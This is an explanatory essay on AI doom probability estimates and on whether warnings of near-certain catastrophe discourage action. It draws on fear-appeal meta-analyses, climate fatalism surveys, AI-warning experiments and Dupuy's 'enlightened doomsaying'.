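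After Amodei's first essay, Häggström compared him to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and offering to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that 85 would have been more accurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz also covered OpenAI's announcement that it wanted to pace development too. These are opinions about whether the proposals go far enough, and turning them into probabilities would be guesswork.

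Some statements from that autumn could be mistaken for revisions. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, uses Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% to show that the term "P(doom)" has suddenly gone mainstream, but Hubinger was stating his view, not reporting a change in it. Yudkowsky and colleagues published their anniversary post on 16 September, almost two weeks before the accord, so the post can't be a response to it.

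The lack of new figures doesn't show that nobody changed their mind. MIRI's estimate of over 90% assumes that governments don't respond aggressively. If the accord made an aggressive response more likely, MIRI's overall P(doom) should fall, but this estimate could stay the same. Other changes would be too small to notice. If the forecaster in the example thought the accord had raised the chance of a halt from 5% to 6%, her P(doom) would fall from 90.75% to 89.9%, and she would probably still say "about 90%".

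Someone who starts with a very high estimate of doom can take good news seriously and still seem not to have changed their mind. If a piece of news is twice as likely in a world where humanity survives as in one where it doesn't, then by Bayes' rule it should double anyone's estimate of the odds of survival. A person with a P(doom) of 50% should drop to about 33%, but one at 99% should drop only to about 98%, even though both have changed their log-odds by one bit.

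### Private life

How much someone should save for retirement depends more on when they expect the catastrophe than on whether they think anyone can prevent it. A person who was sure that AI would kill everyone in 200 years, and that nothing could stop it, should save as usual. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of it happening in the next five years might sensibly save less, even if they believed a treaty could still prevent it.

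The two positions have different implications for how much to save. Suppose a 40-year-old thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires. Her pension would probably be wasted, but there is a 10% chance that she will grow old and need it. She might save less than her neighbours, but still enough to avoid destitution. If she were certain of doom before retirement, she would have no such reason to save. Soares has stopped saving altogether without claiming to be certain, but most people would find it harder to accept a 10% chance of a very poor old age.

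The positions differ more over how to use the money and time this frees up. Someone who assigns a high probability to doom has a reason to donate to alignment research, campaign for a treaty or change careers, if they think it would help. Someone who thinks doom can no longer be averted might spend the money on a long holiday with their children.

That reason depends on caring about other people, though. In the example, 100,000 campaigners together cut P(doom) by 8.5 points, so each person's work improves their own chance of survival by less than one in a million. For a purely selfish person, that wouldn't be worth many evenings of writing to politicians. Such a person could think doom was entirely preventable and still take the holiday.

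## Do warnings of very high risk make people give up?

Warnings of very high risk probably make some people give up. But research on other dangers suggests that frightening messages usually make people slightly more willing to act, particularly if they also hear what they can do. Most of that research is about health, and there is much less evidence about how people react to hearing that AI will probably kill everyone.

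A warning can discourage people even if the person giving it has plenty of hope. A doctor who wants a patient to book an operation may tell her that she will probably die without it, and frighten her so badly that she stops opening his letters. Yudkowsky told readers of his 2022 post to keep working, but one of them blamed the post for months of poor mental health. Conversely, someone who hears that nothing can be done may refuse to believe it and start campaigning.

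### Frightening messages about health

Psychologists call a message that tries to scare people into following its advice a *fear appeal*. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of experiments from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in 248 separate samples. Each experiment measured people who saw a frightening message against a comparison group.

On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person who saw such a message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if the messages had no effect.

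| Type of message | Samples | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Says that people can take the advice or that it works | 92 | 0.43 |
| Doesn't say this | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once | 82 | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 166 | 0.21 |
| Is about the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 |

Some psychologists had predicted that frightening messages would backfire if they offered no way out, because people would try to get rid of the fear instead of the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that these messages still helped on average, though they had about half the effect of messages that did offer a way out.

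That comparison is correlational, because the experiments with hopeful messages may have differed in other ways too. Experiments that tested both kinds of message avoid some of this problem, and a few showed a much bigger gap. In one of the larger ones, with 555 people, the effect was 0.81 when the message gave people confidence in the advice and almost exactly zero when it didn't. The less hopeful message backfired in two small experiments, but another small one showed a large effect with no reassurance.

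Leaving out a remedy is also different from denying that there is one. A poster about lung cancer can leave out quitting without implying that quitting is useless. The average of 0.21 covers every message without an encouraging statement, so it doesn't measure how people respond when they hear that nothing will help.

Making a message more frightening doesn't seem to do much harm. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between moderately and very frightening messages, the difference in effect was close to zero. This is mildly reassuring for people who give very high estimates of doom, although a higher probability isn't necessarily more frightening. Someone already terrified by a 20% chance of extinction may feel much the same about 90%.

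A warning can make some people give up even if it increases participation on average. Suppose it persuades 30 people to join a campaign and makes 10 existing campaigners quit. The campaign gains 20 people overall, but the 10 who quit may have been its most experienced members.

These experiments also differ from AI warnings. About four-fifths of the samples were about health, and in roughly the same share, researchers measured the result on the day people saw the message. The experiments can't show how years of reading about extinction affect someone. Getting a vaccine takes an afternoon and is largely up to the patient, whereas campaigning for a treaty could take years and still fail.

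Even in health, there is little evidence about what people do after a warning. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

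Psychologists have not settled whether messages meant to frighten people work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which opponents say that fear makes people defensive and that such messages work only in very rare cases.

### Believing that it is too late to stop climate change

Campaigners have warned about climate change for decades without getting as much action as they wanted. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, suggest that fatalism may be one reason, since even worried people may do nothing if they think climate change is unstoppable.

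Two national surveys in 2013 asked Americans about this belief. In April, people who accepted that global warming was happening could say in their own words what made them doubt that anyone could reduce it. Of those who answered, 25% said that people didn't care enough or had other priorities, 18% mentioned greed or money, and only 6% said it was too late.

The second survey, in December, measured two kinds of doubt among 1,310 people. *Constructive doubt* is the belief that people could reduce global warming but may not do enough. *Fatalistic doubt* is the belief that nothing people do will help. The survey measured it with statements such as "It's already too late to do anything about global warming". The table shows how each kind of doubt correlated with support for climate policies and with willingness to take political action, such as writing to officials. Correlations range from −1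 (a perfect opposite) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Kind of doubt | Correlation with policy support | Correlation with willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Fatalistic | −0.40 | −0.43 |

Constructive doubt resembles MIRI's pessimism about governments, and fatalistic doubt is closest to the claim that doom can no longer be averted. If the same pattern held for AI, people could be very pessimistic about governments and still campaign, while those who thought it was too late would tend not to.

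The surveys don't show that fatalism causes inaction. Someone who dislikes environmental regulation may find it convenient to say that it is too late. The measure of fatalistic doubt also included the belief that people can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature". Someone who believes this has a reason to oppose limits on carbon dioxide, and may not feel any despair. People with more fatalistic doubt also tended to believe that nature or science would take care of the problem, so many of them probably weren't very worried.

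Hope also mattered. The belief that people would rise to the challenge was more closely linked to willingness to act among those who doubted that people were doing enough. But hope isn't always necessary. In earlier interviews at a climate march, some marchers said they had none and had come out of a sense of duty.

### Experiments on AI warnings

The best experiments on AI warnings tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Different groups read five headlines and opening lines about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New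 York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but in the third, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, although the one in the second experiment came very close.

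This is good evidence against the distraction theory, but people can worry about both dangers and do nothing about either. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, which would be a better test of whether they had given up, but the article concentrates on how people rated the risks. The experiments also didn't compare a likely catastrophe with an inevitable one.

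For most people, disbelief is probably a bigger obstacle than despair. In the third experiment, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, even after reading the frightening headlines. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to get people involved for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see how the danger relates to their own lives.

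Trippenbach and colleagues say that people become more concerned when they hear about job losses and damage to relationships and mental health, and cite a message test with 1,063 people as support. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, so they have practical experience but also a stake in the answer. Their advice may not help MIRI much, because someone who is worried about losing their job to AI might want better unemployment benefits and have no interest in a treaty against superintelligence.

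### Would the climate findings apply to AI?

The climate findings may not carry over to AI. Cutting emissions usually does some good even after the world has missed a target, because less warming is better than more. People who say it is too late to stop climate change can therefore learn that it isn't too late to limit it. Human extinction doesn't come in degrees, so if a halt to AI development fails and superintelligence kills everyone, the campaigners will at most have gained some time.

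Ordinary people can also do less about AI than about climate change. Someone who is frightened about the climate can insulate their house or take the train, and feel that they have made a small contribution. There is no obvious equivalent for superintelligence, so people could feel helpless even when a warning includes a remedy. If they hear that governments could sign a treaty, for example, they still may not see how they can help bring it about.

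A direct test would vary both how likely the catastrophe is and whether people can prevent it:

| | A treaty could prevent it | Nothing can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| **10% chance** | "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and a treaty could prevent it." | "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and nobody can change that." |
| **90% chance** | "There is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone, and a treaty could prevent it." | "There is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone, and nobody can change that." |

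If the high probability discourages people, both messages in the bottom row should do badly. If the lack of a remedy discourages them, both messages in the right-hand column should do badly. Besides asking people how they felt, researchers would check a month later how many had written to a politician. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two messages, they would need about 1,600 people for each message, or 6,400 in total.

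Feldman and Hart (2015) addressed part of this question for climate change in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*. They compared a message about harmful effects alone with messages that also encouraged people to think political action could work, and looked at the roles of hope, fear and anger. But people who read only about the harm can still imagine a solution, so a test of fatalism also needs a message that rules out a solution.

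### The case for announcing disaster

Some philosophers have argued that people need to hear about a coming disaster as if it had already happened. Jean-Pierre Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* retells a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders about Noah, who is tired of having his flood warnings ignored.

Noah dresses in sackcloth and ashes, as if mourning a relative. A crowd gathers and asks who is dead. He tells them that they are. When they ask when it happened, he says "Tomorrow." Then he goes home, washes his face and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks on the door and offers to help build an ark, so that Noah's warning "may become false". A roofer soon joins them.

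Anders's Noah speaks as though the flood were certain, but he wants people to prove him wrong. Hans Jonas, another German philosopher and a friend of Anders, thought it would be very unfair to mock people for raising the alarm about a disaster that never came, since they may have prevented it.

The biblical story of Jonah is an even better example. Jonah walks into the city of Nineveh and announces that it will be overthrown in forty days, without mentioning any way to avoid this. The people believe him, and the king orders everyone to fast and give up violence, on the chance that God will relent. God spares the city in response, and Jonah is furious that his prophecy didn't come true.

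The Jonah paradox is that a prophet of doom has to describe a disaster as unavoidable to get people to avoid it. Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* quotes Dupuy's explanation that the name refers to both the prophet Jonah and Hans Jonas.

Dupuy thinks this is necessary because people often fail to believe what they know. In his 2005 talk *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who before 1914 thought a war with Germany was both probable and impossible. Many people who give a high P(doom) and still pay into a pension may feel something similar.

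The talk also mentions a researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution. If so, people who hear that nothing can be done may conclude that there is no danger. This seems to count against Dupuy's approach, since describing the future as fixed could make people less likely to believe in it.

Dupuy also recognises a logical problem, which is that a prophet who claims to describe the actual future is wrong if people prevent the disaster. A traffic forecast avoids this problem because it describes how bad the roads will be if drivers don't change their plans, so an empty road doesn't prove it wrong. Dupuy's solution is to describe a future in which people avoid the disaster "barring an accident". If the chance of an accident is 1%, the fear of disaster prevents it 99% of the time. He thinks the fear would stop working if that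 chance fell to zero, because there would be no future disaster to fear.

People would need a small remaining chance of disaster to fear it only if the future were already fixed, as Dupuy asks readers to suppose. Ordinarily, people can fear something that would happen if they did nothing, even if their precautions will certainly prevent it. A driver stops for a train because it would kill him if he didn't, even if stopping makes him completely safe.

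### When people take the prophet literally

One objection is that some people will believe the prophet and give up. Dupuy raises it himself in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), an attack on the French "collapsologists", who study the coming collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote that collapse was certain within a few years of 2030 and that people could now change its course only marginally. Dupuy says such announcements discourage people from acting and so make collapse more likely.

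He also complains that collapsologists credit him with an idea he calls absurd, that treating a catastrophe as certain gives people the best chance of avoiding it. He wants a prophecy to keep the disaster faintly visible, like a watermark, but to be mostly about how people avoid it, which is very different from telling them that they are doomed.

Dupuy quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who thought that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, and that people who are certain of peace do the same by becoming careless. Neither offers data. The American climate surveys fit what they say about fatalism, but the results could also reflect people's politics.

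Jonah's prophecy left the people of Nineveh no room for hope, but they didn't take it literally. They believed in a God who could change his mind, so they had someone to appeal to. People who hear that competition between companies has made an AI catastrophe unavoidable have no such reason to look for an exception, and may simply believe it.

Dupuy reads Jonas as saying that an effective prophet of doom must announce a future he knows won't happen. An AI researcher who told the public that nothing could prevent doom, while privately thinking a treaty could, would be lying. If people found out, they would have good reason to doubt the researcher's other warnings, including the true ones. MIRI doesn't need to take this risk because its warning is conditional, so it could still be correct if everyone listened and the disaster never came.
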